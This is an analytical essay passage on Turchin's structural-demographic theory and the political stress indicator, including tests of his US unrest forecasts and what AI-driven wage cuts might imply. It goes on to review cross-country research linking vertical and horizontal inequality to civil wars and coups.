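Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, listed 1,590 violent events to find out whether America had cycles of unrest like those of older societies. He took most of them from earlier researchers' catalogues and newspaper archives. He counted an event if somebody died and it set a group against another group or an individual, or an individual against a group or institution. Riots make up 56 percent of the list and lynchings 28 percent. The rest are terrorist attacks, assassinations and what he calls rampages, meaning mass shootings aimed at a workplace, a school or the government.

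He left out the Civil War of 1861–65, which killed 620,000 people. The next deadliest event, the New York draft riots of 1863, killed about 1,000. Leaving the war out makes sense in a study of trends, but it removes the only time in the period when the American state broke down. The war set regions against each other over slavery, so it was closer to a conflict over horizontal inequality than to a revolt of the poor.

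The first quarter of the nineteenth century was peaceful in the United States. Deaths from political violence, relative to population, then rose more than a hundredfold between 1820 and 1860, stayed high until 1920 and fell about fiftyfold over the next three decades. Alongside this long rise and fall, the number of violent events peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970.

Around 1870, assassins targeted black and white Republican politicians in the South, and vigilantes were active in the West. Around 1920 there were race riots, lethal strikes and anarchist terrorism. At least 26 major race riots in 1919 killed more than 1,000 people, and in 1921 the government used military aircraft against its own citizens during an armed miners' uprising at Blair Mountain, West Virginia. Many in the elite thought revolution was close, and Turchin does not dismiss this as paranoia, but no revolution came. Violence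 peaked again around 1970, with urban riots, campus violence and assassinations, but this peak was much milder.

Turchin attributes the 50-year cycle to memory. People who have lived through serious violence want no more of it and keep the peace while they are in charge. Two generations later, the people in charge have no such memories. This idea is separate from structural-demographic theory, and it does not hold everywhere, since Chinese records show no 50-year cycle.

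He also compared political violence with five long-run series, including the largest American fortune divided by the median wage, a rough measure of wealth concentration. All five correlated with violence in the direction the theory implies, with coefficients of 0.44 to 0.68. However, the 230 years contain only one complete long wave. Any two series that each rise and fall once will correlate if the rises roughly coincide, so the evidence is closer to one observation than to 230. The 1970 peak in violence is also hard to explain by inequality, because American incomes were then about as equal as they have ever been.

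Many events are missing from the records. Turchin compared 538 riots in a catalogue by the historian Paul Gilje with 307 that he found in the archive of one newspaper, the Hartford Courant. Only 115 were on both lists. If the lists were independent samples, the total number of reported riots would be about 538 × 307 ÷ 115, or 1,436, and the two lists together would contain about half of them. The gap for lynchings is far larger. The database has 451 victims between 1882 and 1964, but a standard reference work has at least 4,745, because many newspapers did not bother to report the killing of black Southerners. The two riot lists rise and fall at much the same times, so the peaks are probably real, but Turchin warns against comparing the level of violence in distant eras.

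What counts as political violence is also a matter of judgement. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), thought Turchin's definitions reasonable but noted that they leave the researcher a lot of freedom. The clearest example is rampages, which account for most of the growth in terrorism, broadly defined, since 1980. Turchin counts them as political because the shooters attack an institution rather than particular people, but someone who regarded them as crime would see a much weaker upward trend.

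### Where the 2010 forecast came from

Audiences at Turchin's talks on ancient and medieval states kept asking where America was in the cycle. *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (Turchin, 2020) says he began collecting American data around 2006 and had a working model by early 2010, when *Nature* asked a number of scientists what they expected from the next decade. He writes that he sent *Nature* the American results because they scared him.

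Turchin's letter was too short to contain his model, which he published three years later. At the time, a Lexington Institute commentary, *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, described the letter as an argument that America and Europe were in the middle of a predictable 50-year cycle. Turchin and Korotayev say that the forecast came from the political stress indicator (PSI), and that forecasters should not make predictions by counting the years since the last outbreak. But the peaks of 1870, 1920 and 1970 also point to 2020, as Turchin noted in 2012. Both methods gave the same decade, so its events cannot show which method was right.

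### The modern formula

The version of the PSI for modern America still multiplies Goldstone's three components together, but it changes what goes into each.

| Component | Formula |
|---|---|
| Popular (mass mobilisation potential) | (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A |
| Elite (elite mobilisation potential) | (1/ε) × E/(s × N) |
| State (fiscal distress) | (Y/G) × (1 − T) |

In the popular component, w is the relative wage, a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person. If it falls by a fifth, 1/w rises by a quarter. N_urb/N is the share of the population that lives in cities, and A is the share aged 20 to 29. Neither share has changed much in America lately, so nearly all the change in this component comes from the relative wage.

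The elite component combines competition for money with competition for office. ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per person, so 1/ε rises when elite incomes fall relative to GDP per person. E is the number of people in the elite, N is the population and s is the number of government employees per person. If the elite doubles in size and the government does not grow, twice as many people compete for each government job.

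In the state component, Y/G is the national debt divided by GDP, and T is the share of people who trust the government. Turchin and Korotayev measure 1 − T as the share of people in Pew Research Center surveys who trust Washington only some of the time or never. If three-quarters of people already distrust the government, 1 − T can rise by only another third, whereas the debt ratio has no fixed upper limit.

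Turchin and Korotayev do not measure elite incomes or elite numbers. They calculate both from the relative wage. If λ is the share of the population in the labour force, then λw is the share of GDP that goes to workers, and the elite receives the rest. With e standing for the elite's share of the population, the average elite income is

ε = (1 − λw)/e

and the elite grows at the rate

de/dt = μ₀ × (w₀ − w)/w

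where w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and μ₀ sets the speed. When the wage is below w₀, employers do well, more people become rich enough to join the elite, and e rises every year until the wage recovers.

Substituting the first equation into the elite component gives e²/(s × (1 − λw)). The size of the elite is squared because each new member both lowers the others' average income and adds another competitor for office.

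### What the formula implies for AI

Suppose half the population is in the labour force and the relative wage is 1.0, so workers receive half of GDP. AI then cuts the relative wage to 0.8, which raises the popular component by 25 percent. The elite's share of GDP grows from 50 to 60 percent. If the elite's numbers stay the same, each member is 20 percent richer on average and the elite component falls by 17 percent. The product of the two components then rises by only 4 percent (1.25 × 0.83). If the elite also grows by a fifth, its component is 1.44 times (1.2 squared) what it would be with constant numbers, and the PSI rises by 50 percent. If the elite shrinks by a fifth instead, the PSI falls by a third.

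The table extends the example to larger wage cuts, with the state component constant and the starting position set to 1.

| Relative wage | Workers' share of GDP | PSI, elite numbers unchanged | PSI, elite a fifth larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 1.56 | 2.25 |

The prediction therefore depends much more on how many people compete for the gains than on how large the gains are. With elite numbers fixed, the PSI varies with 1/(L × (1 − L)), where L is workers' share of GDP. That expression is lowest when L is one half and changes little near that point, which is why moving workers' share from 60 to 45 percent barely affected the index in the Chilean example. America's labour share is now about one half. If it fell to 40 percent and the elite did not grow, the PSI would rise by about 4 percent, even though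 American workers would have suffered the largest loss of income share on record.

Turchin would answer that the elite will grow, because in the growth equation it grows whenever wages are low. He reasons that cheap labour lets many clever, hard-working or lucky people build fortunes, and that they then want status and power. That was plausible for factory owners and merchants, who needed hired workers, but it is less plausible for AI if most of the profit goes to the existing shareholders of a few firms. The equation contains only the wage, so it predicts the same number of new rich people whether three firms share the profit or ten thousand do.

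Using average elite income creates a second difficulty. Suppose an elite has 100 members, each with an income of 10. AI raises one member's income to 400 and cuts everyone else's to 8. The average rises from 10 to about 12, so the formula shows elite competition easing by 16 percent, although 99 of the 100 are worse off and may be furious. The median would show the decline, falling from 10 to 8. An average that includes a few enormous fortunes can mask the losses of displaced lawyers and programmers, the elite group that AI seems most likely to create.

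AI could also affect the PSI through the state component, which the example holds constant. If the government taxed owners lightly and borrowed to support displaced workers, a rise in debt from 100 to 125 percent of GDP would raise the PSI as much as the fall in the relative wage from 1.0 to 0.8 does through the popular component. If the government taxed owners successfully and paid down debt, the state component would fall. Neither outcome depends on the size of the elite.

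### Did the forecast come true?

In early 2020, Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against the Cross-National Time-Series archive, which has yearly figures on more than 200 countries. They counted anti-government demonstrations and riots from 1946 to 2018. Demonstrations were peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people against the government or its policies, and riots were clashes in which more than 100 people used physical force.

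In the United States, both kinds of event surged in the late 1960s, fell and stayed low until 2010, then rose about tenfold. Britain's earlier peak was smaller and came in the early 1980s, but its rise after 2010 was similar. France, Italy and Spain had different histories of unrest before 2010, but all three saw a similar increase afterwards. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast was accurate.

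The forecast was bold because violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and the psychologist Steven Pinker was about to publish a widely read book arguing that violence was in decline. Extending the trend in unrest would have produced the wrong forecast for the next decade.

The evidence is less impressive as a test of the formula. The letter predicted an increase but not its size, so any clear increase would have confirmed it. Much of the increase was also in peaceful demonstrations, which Turchin had not counted as political instability in his 2012 database because he considered them part of the normal life of a democracy. After 2010 the United States had about five demonstrations for every riot. Riots increased about as steeply, so this objection weakens the result but does not overturn it.

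Turchin and Korotayev also compared the archive with Turchin's own list of American violence and found similar broad trends. But the comparison ends in 2010, and all the evidence that confirms the forecast comes from later years.

The timing across countries is probably the biggest problem. Turchin and Korotayev had a PSI only for the United States and Britain. If France, Italy and Spain all became restless at about the same time despite different wages, elites and public debts, a shared shock is an obvious explanation. The 2008 financial crisis and the austerity that followed hit all five countries. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that the PSI leaves out influences from abroad and that modern countries are too closely connected to count as independent cases.

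In a postscript about the events of 2020, they treated Floyd's death as a trigger and the pandemic as a shock that made an already fragile system worse. They added that past periods of heightened instability had a median length of 10 to 15 years. A period of that length that began soon after 2010 would be ending about now.

### Georgescu's test

The most serious challenge to the American model is *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (2023), in which Oana-Maria Georgescu of the European Central Bank compared three predictions she drew from the theory with American data.

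The first prediction is that a surplus of workers pushed down relative wages. Georgescu used estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of wage changes between 1980 and 2016 in 500 groups of American workers, defined by traits such as age, sex and education. Automation accounted for 63 percent of the differences in wage changes between the groups, and labour supply for about 11 percent. Automation also explains about half of the fall in labour's share of income over the period. Trade with China also contributed, and the decline of trade unions contributed less.

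This weakens the theory's explanation of why wages fell behind, but it makes the popular component more relevant to AI. If machines held down relative wages before 2016 more than population or immigration did, a far more capable technology could lower them further, and a fall in the relative wage has the same effect in the formula whatever its cause.

The second prediction is that as relative wages fall, elite numbers grow, while average elite income first rises and then falls as too many people share the surplus. Turchin and Korotayev's calculated elite income follows this pattern, peaking around 1987 and then dropping steeply. Georgescu replaced the calculated figures with measured ones. She measured elite income as the share of national income going to the richest fifth of households, and elite numbers as the share of households with incomes above $150,000 a year in 2020 dollars. Elite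 numbers rose as predicted, but elite income rose steadily instead of peaking and falling.

She then recalculated the PSI with the measured elite. Turchin and Korotayev's version climbs steeply after 2010, but hers is flat from the 1960s to 2020 because the elite's rising income cancels its rising numbers. She also calculated it with law students per 10,000 Americans and the incomes of law graduates, a group that Turchin regards as a good sign of frustrated ambition. Enrolment held steady until 2009 and then fell. Graduates' pay dropped to 75 percent of its pre-crisis level by 2011 but had reached 154 percent of it by 2019. This version is also mostly flat, with a peak in 2010.

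A flat index would not have warned of a turbulent decade, which is a serious problem for Turchin's 2010 forecast. The forecast may have succeeded because of how he measured the elite, or because the decade was going to be turbulent for other reasons.

The third prediction is that the PSI anticipates unrest. To test this, Georgescu regressed the yearly number of American demonstrations from 1946 to 2018 on the relative wage, public debt, the share of people in their twenties and distrust of government. Together they explained about 18 percent of the variation. She had to leave out elite numbers and incomes because both were so closely correlated with the relative wage that the regression could not separate their effects.

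Georgescu's evidence also has weaknesses. Her two elite measures describe different groups, since the richest fifth is a fixed share of households, while the number of households above $150,000 grows as the country gets richer. A fifth of all households is also a very broad elite, and few of its members want high political office. The low figure of 18 percent is partly to be expected from a regression on yearly counts, because the theory is about pressure that builds over decades and is not meant to predict the year in which protests will come.

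But she is right that nobody had measured elite overproduction, the most distinctive part of the theory, in the model that made it famous. The forecast also depends on which reasonable proxy one picks, so it is not yet reliable. Her analysis supports the role of inequality more than that of elite overproduction. She shows that the relative wage drives much of the calculated rise in the PSI, and she cites a study of 71 countries that links inequality to instability.

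The two sides also give opposite advice on education. Turchin's 2010 letter warned against expanding universities beyond the economy's capacity to absorb graduates. Georgescu replies that demand for skilled workers has outrun supply for most of the period since 1850, so restricting university places would widen inequality. Her evidence on graduate pay predates capable AI and may no longer hold if AI reduces demand for graduates. Turchin's view seems to have softened. *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, a page on his website, summarises an October 2026 article in Le Monde in which he opposed restricting access to university.

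The same page lists items on the theory from September 2025 to November 2026, and none of them is a reply to Georgescu. One is a study of Japan that he wrote with Georg Orlandi, which compares the theory's drivers of instability with those of other theories and forecasts unrest up to 2050. The two plan to check the result in ten years.

Such checks are rare. In their 2026 review, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 35 works on structural-demographic theory. Sixteen applied it to a particular case, eleven were theoretical or secondary, four were computational and two put it into mathematical form. Only two set out to test it. The retrospective by Turchin and Korotayev, who developed the model, confirmed it, while the paper by Georgescu, an outsider, did not. Most of the applications reported that the theory fitted but did not say what would have counted as a bad fit.

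### The thresholds for the 2020s

In January 2017, after several people had challenged Turchin to be more precise, his *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* set two thresholds on the scale of his 2012 database. He expected more than 100 lethal events and more than 5 deaths per million people over five years, which would be worse than 1970 and perhaps as bad as the 1920s. He wrote that the theory was wrong if violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025.

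In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin (2026) reported that the latest five-year period had just exceeded 100 events, and counted this as further support for the theory. He does not mention the threshold for deaths, which was almost certainly not met. Five deaths per million in a country of about 340 million people is about 1,700 deaths. With only slightly more than 100 events, each would have to kill about 17 people on average, but nearly half of the events in the original database killed one. Reaching 1,700 deaths would take about ten attacks as deadly as the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people.

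Turchin had warned in 2017 that deaths were an unstable measure, because a single disaster can dominate them, and that modern medicine saves people who would once have died of gunshot wounds. Both points are fair, but he knew them when he set the threshold. The count of events is also biased in the prediction's favor. Newspapers report killings more completely now than they did a century ago, and the country has more than three times as many people as in 1920, so a hundred events in five years is a much lower rate per person than it was then.

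The kind of violence is different too. In 2012 Turchin wrote that if the recent wave of mass shootings reflected deeper trouble, other forms of political violence should join it, as in every earlier peak. Otherwise, the shootings would eventually stop without wider effects on society. By 2026 he reported that individuals, not groups, were responsible for most of the current violence. That fits neither possibility neatly, since the violence has grown without becoming collective.

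An event count also gives every event equal weight. The attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, when a crowd tried to stop Congress from confirming an election result, counts as one event, and so does a lone gunman's attack on his former workplace. The first is far more important to anyone worried about revolution or democratic erosion.

Turchin now plans to adapt the model to twelve more countries and publish forecasts for each. These would test the model much better than the American forecast did, especially if some predict unrest and others calm, because a global shock could not make both kinds of forecast look right.

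### Political violence and hostility to AI in 2025 and 2026

American politics has become more dangerous for the people in it. In June 2025 a gunman killed a Democratic state lawmaker and her husband in Minnesota. In August a critic of the Covid-19 vaccine fired hundreds of shots at the headquarters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and killed a police officer. On 10 September a gunman shot and killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* (2025) notes that Kirk's killing intensified fears of escalation. It also describes a surge in extremist attacks, mostly from the right, and links the wider instability to economic inequality, racial tension and loss of trust in democratic institutions.

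The number of deaths is still small. Outside the Beltway's *American Political Violence Highest in Decades* cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which attacks classed as extreme right killed three people in 2025 and attacks classed as extreme left killed one. Turchin's threshold is about 340 deaths a year, though the think tank's totals for left and right omit attacks with other or unclear motives and most of the mass shootings that Turchin includes. But a few assassinations can frighten politicians and change how they behave without adding much to any index of violence, so low totals don't prove that a democracy is healthy.

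Nothing in these cases connects the violence to AI, but Turchin does see AI as a background pressure. In a June 2025 interview reposted in Guardians of Democracy's *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* (2025), he listed its impact on professionals among the pressures that have worsened since his forecast, along with stagnant real wages and uncontrolled public finances. In his formula, that impact would matter through the number of displaced professionals who still expect elite careers, but the model calculates this number from wages instead of measuring it.

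Hostility to AI itself has so far been mostly peaceful. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

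The margin overstates how united the country is, because a measure usually reaches the ballot in towns where enough people already object. Still, such a consistent result across ten states suggests that the opposition is not confined to one party or region.

Opposition to data centres partly resembles the attacks on threshing machines in 1830. A data centre, like a thresher, is a visible object in a particular place, and the people who live near it bear the burdens while the profits go elsewhere. But the labourers who broke threshers, unlike the opponents of data centres, had no vote, and they were losing a large part of their winter income. The opponents of data centres complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, rather than lost jobs or the wealth of AI companies' owners.

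## Civil wars and coups since 1945

It is hard to tell from one country's history whether inequality brought down its government or was merely present. There have been enough civil wars and coups since 1945 for researchers to compare nearly every country, including the many that had neither, which avoids selection on the outcome. Most of these comparisons find little or no link between vertical inequality and civil war. Horizontal inequality is more clearly linked to civil war, and some evidence suggests that vertical inequality makes coups more likely.

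### What a cross-country regression can show

Researchers usually start with a table that has a row for each country in each year. One column is 1 if a civil war began that year and 0 if not, and the others contain income per person, population, inequality and so on. They then fit a logit, an equation in which the logarithm of the odds of war is a weighted sum of the other columns. The odds are the chance that a war starts divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a column's weight, or coefficient, is b, adding one unit to that column multiplies the odds by e^b, if the other columns stay the same. For example, a coefficient of 0.2 means 22 percent higher odds per unit.

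Such an equation can show whether wars started more often in unequal countries than in equal ones with similar incomes and populations, but not whether inequality was the reason. Countries such as Brazil and Denmark differ in many ways that no dataset covers, and wars can change inequality, as Walter Scheidel argues. Controlling for more variables can also hide an effect. If inequality makes a country poorer, and poverty makes war more likely, an equation that holds income constant leaves out the part of inequality's effect that works through poverty.

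### From a positive result to none

Alesina and Perotti (1996), in *Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment*, studied 71 countries between 1960 and 1985 and concluded that income inequality fuels discontent and makes countries less stable, which in turn discourages investment. They measured instability with an index that combines more and less violent kinds of unrest, and estimated equations for the index and for investment together. The finding held under several changes to the model. But because the index is a composite, the results don't show whether inequality is associated with riots, coups or wars.

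Two studies that looked only at civil war found no link to income inequality. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) covered 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and counted conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people. Income inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, had no significant association with the start of a war, whether tested alone or with other variables, so the controls for income cannot have hidden its effect. Fearon and Laitin had Gini figures for only 108 countries and filled in missing years by interpolation. They called the data poor and claimed only that there appeared to be no powerful relationship.

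Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, used a stricter definition of war, requiring at least 1,000 combat deaths a year, with each side suffering at least 5 percent of them. They found 79 such wars between 1960 and 1999. When they compared five-year episodes in which a war broke out with those that stayed peaceful, the average income Gini was 41.0 before wars and 40.6 in peaceful episodes. Land ownership was slightly more equal before wars, with a Gini of 63.1 against 64.1. In their regressions, the coefficients on income inequality (0.015, standard error 0.018) and land inequality (0.461, standard error 1.305) were not distinguishable from zero.

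Inequality may still affect the risk of civil war. The size of the standard error suggests that the income Gini in this regression runs from 0 to 100. If so, the best estimate is that a Gini ten points higher raises the odds of war by 16 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 18 percent lower odds to 65 percent higher. An increase of 65 percent would matter a great deal. The interval is wide partly because only 41 of the wars happened in countries and years with income Gini data. These results are good evidence against the idea that unequal countries are several times more likely to have a civil war, but weak evidence that inequality is harmless.

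### What predicted civil war instead

Poverty did predict civil war. In Fearon and Laitin's study, each $1,000 less in yearly income per person (in 1985 prices) was associated with 41 percent higher odds of a war starting in a given year. The table gives their estimates of the chance of a civil war over ten years for a country at the median on the other variables.

| Characteristic | Lower risk | Higher risk |
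|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 1% at $9,505 | 18% at $573 |
| Mountains | 6.5% with none | 13.2% with about half the country mountainous |
| Population | 6.4% at 1.4 million | 16.4% at 56.3 million |
| Oil | 10% for a country that is not an exporter | 21% for a major exporter |

The odds of war were also about five times higher in a state's first two years of independence, and 67 percent higher after a recent upheaval in how the country was governed. Ethnic diversity made no clear difference among countries with similar incomes.

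Fearon and Laitin explain this pattern by the way rebels fight. Many civil wars that killed thousands of civilians involved only a few hundred or a few thousand active rebels. A band that small can fight without widespread public anger if it has mountains to hide in, villagers too frightened to inform on it, and a government too poor or disorganised to find it. In their view, grievances are too common to explain why war breaks out in one country and not another.

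Collier and Hoeffler reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing motive from opportunity. Income averaged $1,645 per person in countries that were about to have a war and $4,219 in peaceful ones. The countries about to have a war also had slower economic growth and fewer boys in secondary school, 30 percent compared with 44 percent. Collier and Hoeffler suggest that rebel leaders can recruit more easily when young men have little to lose by joining. They cite the civil war that followed Russia's 1917 revolution, when soldiers, most of them peasants, deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter because they had a harvest to bring in.

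The two teams disagree about details. Collier and Hoeffler found the highest risk where raw material exports made up about a third of GDP, but Fearon and Laitin did not find this pattern in their own data. Collier (2009) describes a paper he co-wrote a few years later as "replicating, overturning, and extending" the earlier results. The finding that poor countries have more civil wars is much more secure than any explanation of it. Low income could be a sign of weak government, cheap recruits, or hardship that people might be rebelling against.

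### Inequality between groups

Countries with the same national Gini can differ greatly in inequality between ethnic groups. Suppose half of a country's people earn 10 and the other half earn 30, which gives a Gini of 25. If the country has two equally large ethnic groups, each with the same mix of rich and poor, the groups have the same average income. If all the poor belong to one group and all the rich to the other, the Gini is still 25, but one group earns three times as much as the other. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) argue in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* that this is why earlier studies found no link between inequality and civil war. They found that country-level measures based on differences between groups predict civil war better than the Gini does.

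The wealth of an ethnic group is hard to measure because most governments publish no such figures and household surveys cover mainly developing countries. In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) estimated it by combining two datasets. One divides the world into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, about 110 kilometres across at the equator, and estimates each cell's economic output in 1990. The other maps where each politically relevant ethnic group lives. Overlaying the two, the researchers added up the output inside each group's territory and divided it by the number of people there. Where a cell was only partly inside a territory, they split the cell's output in proportion to population.

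This gave them g, a group's output per person, which they compared with G, the national average. They measured inequality as [ln(g/G)]², which is zero for a group at the average and equally high for a group with twice the average and one with half of it. On their map of Yugoslavia in 1990, Slovenes and Croats were well above the average and the Albanians of Kosovo far below it. Within ten years Slovenia, Croatia and Kosovo had all seen fighting over independence.

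They then checked which groups became involved in a new civil war between 1991 and 2005, meaning that a rebel organisation fought in the group's name and recruited from it. The main sample contains 42 such cases and is limited to groups of at least 500,000 people, because the map method is unreliable for smaller ones. The odds of war were 2.3 times as high for a group half or twice as rich as the national average as for a group at the average (the coefficient on inequality was 1.73, and e^(1.73 × ln(2)²) is 2.3). For a group a third or three times as rich as the average, they were about 8 times as high. Exclusion from national government separately multiplied the odds by 3.2. The odds for a group that was both excluded and half as rich as the average were therefore about seven times those for an average group with a share of power.

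Cederman and colleagues think inequality between groups can lead to civil war because people who belong to a recognisable group compare it with others and resent differences they consider unjust. The group's existing networks make it easier to turn that resentment into action. Rich groups can also rebel, because they may feel they are paying for poorer regions.

The direction of their result is more reliable than its size. When they included the smaller groups, the odds for a group half or twice as rich as the average were only 1.4 times as high, and the same was true when they extended the main sample back to 1946. They had economic data for only one year, so they had to assume that groups' relative wealth changes slowly. War may itself have made some groups poorer, but dropping every group that was already fighting in 1990 left the result almost unchanged. In Myanmar, where the official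 figures are unreliable, the map shows hardly any difference in wealth between the centre and the much poorer borderlands. Such errors would probably make the effect look smaller than it is.

Other research mostly agrees. The Asia Foundation's *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2020), a review of the evidence, reports that most studies find a higher likelihood of civil war where ethnic or regional groups are economically or politically unequal. *Horizontal inequalities, the political environment and civil conflict*, a study of 55 developing countries, finds that a democracy with large educational gaps between regions is about twice as likely to face conflict as an autocracy with the same gaps. Voters may be able to remove a government peacefully, as many did in the countries Campante and Chor studied, but a regional minority can lose every election.

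Vertical inequality may still affect what kind of conflict a country has. *Ethnicity, class and civil war* (2016) tested this with data from more than 100 countries. People tend to fight along ethnic lines where ethnic groups differ greatly in wealth and each is fairly equal internally, while conflict along class lines is more likely where the groups are similar in overall wealth and each contains both rich and poor.

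### Coups

A coup needs far fewer people than a civil war, and the plotters already have weapons. *Why class inequality breeds coups but not civil wars* (Houle, 2016) studied 128 developing countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that inequality between social classes made coups more likely but had no discernible effect on civil wars.

Houle argues that inequality affects civil war in two opposite ways. It makes people more likely to fight over who gets what. But rulers of unequal countries also do less structural coup-proofing, which means dividing the armed forces into rival units so that no one commander can seize power. Their armies are therefore stronger, and strong armies defeat rebels before a rebellion becomes a war. The two effects roughly cancel for civil war, but both make coups more likely, because there is more to fight over and the army is better able to take power. Houle found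 some support for each step, including more civil wars where rulers had divided their forces.

This fits the idea that the rich break the rules out of fear, but it does not show that the rich were behind the coups. Soldiers can also seize power on behalf of the poor, or for themselves. Bjørnskov, Knoll and Rode (2022) found in *A Time to Plot, A Time to Reap* that successful coups raise the poorest fifth's share of consumption and lower the richest fifth's. If wealthy people were organising most coups to protect their fortunes, we would expect the opposite.

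*Policy Change and Coups* (2015) reports that in very unequal societies the risk of a coup rises considerably when the government makes a major change of policy, and argues that the plotters come from the part of the elite that stands to lose from the change. In sub-Saharan Africa, ethnic ties may matter too. Houle and Bodea (2017), in *Ethnic inequality and coups in sub-Saharan Africa*, point out that many plotters there recruit from their own ethnic group, and argue that this is easier when ethnic groups differ greatly in wealth and wealth is fairly equal within each group.

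Inequality is probably not the main cause of coups. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tested 66 factors that other researchers had proposed, using data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran regressions with many combinations of these factors to see whether each one's effect persisted. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out as predictors of coups. Inequality could still contribute indirectly, since Houle finds that it makes political violence more common.

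### Elites on the way up

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels doubt that fear of the poor explains regime change at all. In the Acemoglu and Robinson model, the rich share power because the poor might revolt. In *Inequality and Democratisation*, Ansell and Samuels argue that the pressure comes from people who are getting rich but have no political rights, such as factory owners in a country run by landowners. These people worry less about poor voters taxing them than about the rulers taking what they have earned.

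Their model has a landed elite in power, a bourgeoisie that earns most of its money from industry, and a mass of poor people who play no part in the basic version. The elite takes a share t_A of everyone else's income. If the bourgeoisie wins power, it sets a tax t_P that everyone pays and spends the money on public goods, which are worth V to it. A rebellion succeeds with probability p and costs the bourgeoisie c. With Y as its income, the bourgeoisie gains by rebelling if

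p × [(t_A − t_P) × Y + V] > c

Suppose t_A is 40 percent, t_P is 10 percent, Y is 100 and p is 0.2. Leaving out V, the left side is 0.2 × 30, or 6. If industry grows and Y doubles, the bourgeoisie has twice as much to protect. Ansell and Samuels also assume that a richer bourgeoisie is more likely to win, so p might rise to 0.4. The left side is then 0.4 × 60, or 24. If rebelling costs 15, the bourgeoisie would rebel after the boom but not before it.

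Income inequality usually rises when a new industry takes off, so this model implies that autocracies with high income inequality are more likely to become democracies. Unequal land ownership has the opposite effect, because it makes the existing elite richer relative to its challengers. *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization* (Ansell and Samuels, 2015) reports strong support for both predictions. It also compares Britain in 1867, when the Second Reform Act passed, with China in 1880. Britain, the one that became a democracy, had the higher income Gini, at 51 compared with China's 24.

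That comparison illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because Britain and China also differed in many other ways. The poor also mattered more in Britain than the basic model allows, since the Swing riots affected the election of 1831. But a large part of the upper class had its own reasons to want reform, and Grey's strategy in 1832 was to win over the kind of people Ansell and Samuels describe. Haggard and Kaufman are less confident that inequality has any stable relationship with regime change, and note in *Inequality and Regime Change* that attempts to demonstrate one have given mixed results.

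### Why the studies disagree

Bad data are one reason. National statistics offices rarely measured incomes in the countries where most civil wars happened, and it is hard to start during a war. Radatz and Baten (2022) suggest that earlier studies may have found no effect because large-scale figures on income inequality, especially for Africa, begin only in the 1980s. Such measurement errors tend to push an estimated effect towards zero.

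The events are also rare. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) records 45 occasions between March 2001 and March 2014 on which a leader lost or gained power outside the rules, in up to 168 countries. Only 16 coups took place in almost the same period. With so few cases, a handful of doubtful ones can change a result.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a civil war. Collier and Hoeffler's list includes Romania in December 1989, when crowds and then the army turned on the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Most people would call that a revolution. The conflict list that Cederman and colleagues relied on includes fighting that killed as few as 25 people in a year, while the other two studies required at least 1,000 deaths. Small ethnic rebellions that the earlier studies left out may therefore explain part of the disagreement. The choice of list matters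 less for some findings than for others. Fearon and Laitin repeated their analysis with three other lists of wars, whose dates often differed from theirs, and the effects of poverty, terrain and new statehood hardly changed.

The hardest problem is that inequality changes slowly. The best way to rule out lasting differences between countries is to compare each country with itself over time, as Bai and Jia did with Chinese prefectures. If a country's Gini changes by only two or three points in thirty years, this method has very little variation to work with. Researchers then have to compare countries with one another, and those countries also differ in many other ways. Cramer (2003), in *Does inequality cause conflict?*, warned against expecting such comparisons to predict conflict well.

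In a study published in 2025, Radatz and Baten built a measure that combines several dimensions of inequality for 193 countries from 1810 to 2010. *Economic inequality increases risk of civil war*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the study, reports that inequality raises the risk, and that more progressive income taxes and wider access to good schools reduce it. This is the best reason to doubt the older null results, because two centuries leave much more time for inequality to change. But the early figures are less reliable. Nobody surveyed household incomes in most of these places in 1810, and many of them were then colonies or parts of empires, so the figures must depend on indirect evidence. The study makes a moderate effect of vertical inequality more believable, but it does not show that this effect is as strong as that of inequality between groups.

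There is more evidence on sudden changes in income than on inequality. Laville's *Internal Conflicts and Shocks. A Narrative Meta-Analysis* combines 2,464 estimates from 64 studies of developing countries and corrects for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Good farming years were associated with less local conflict, but bad years had no effect on average. This suggests that economic losses do not always lead to violence, though losing an occupation, unlike a bad harvest, may be permanent.

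### Which kind of inequality AI would widen

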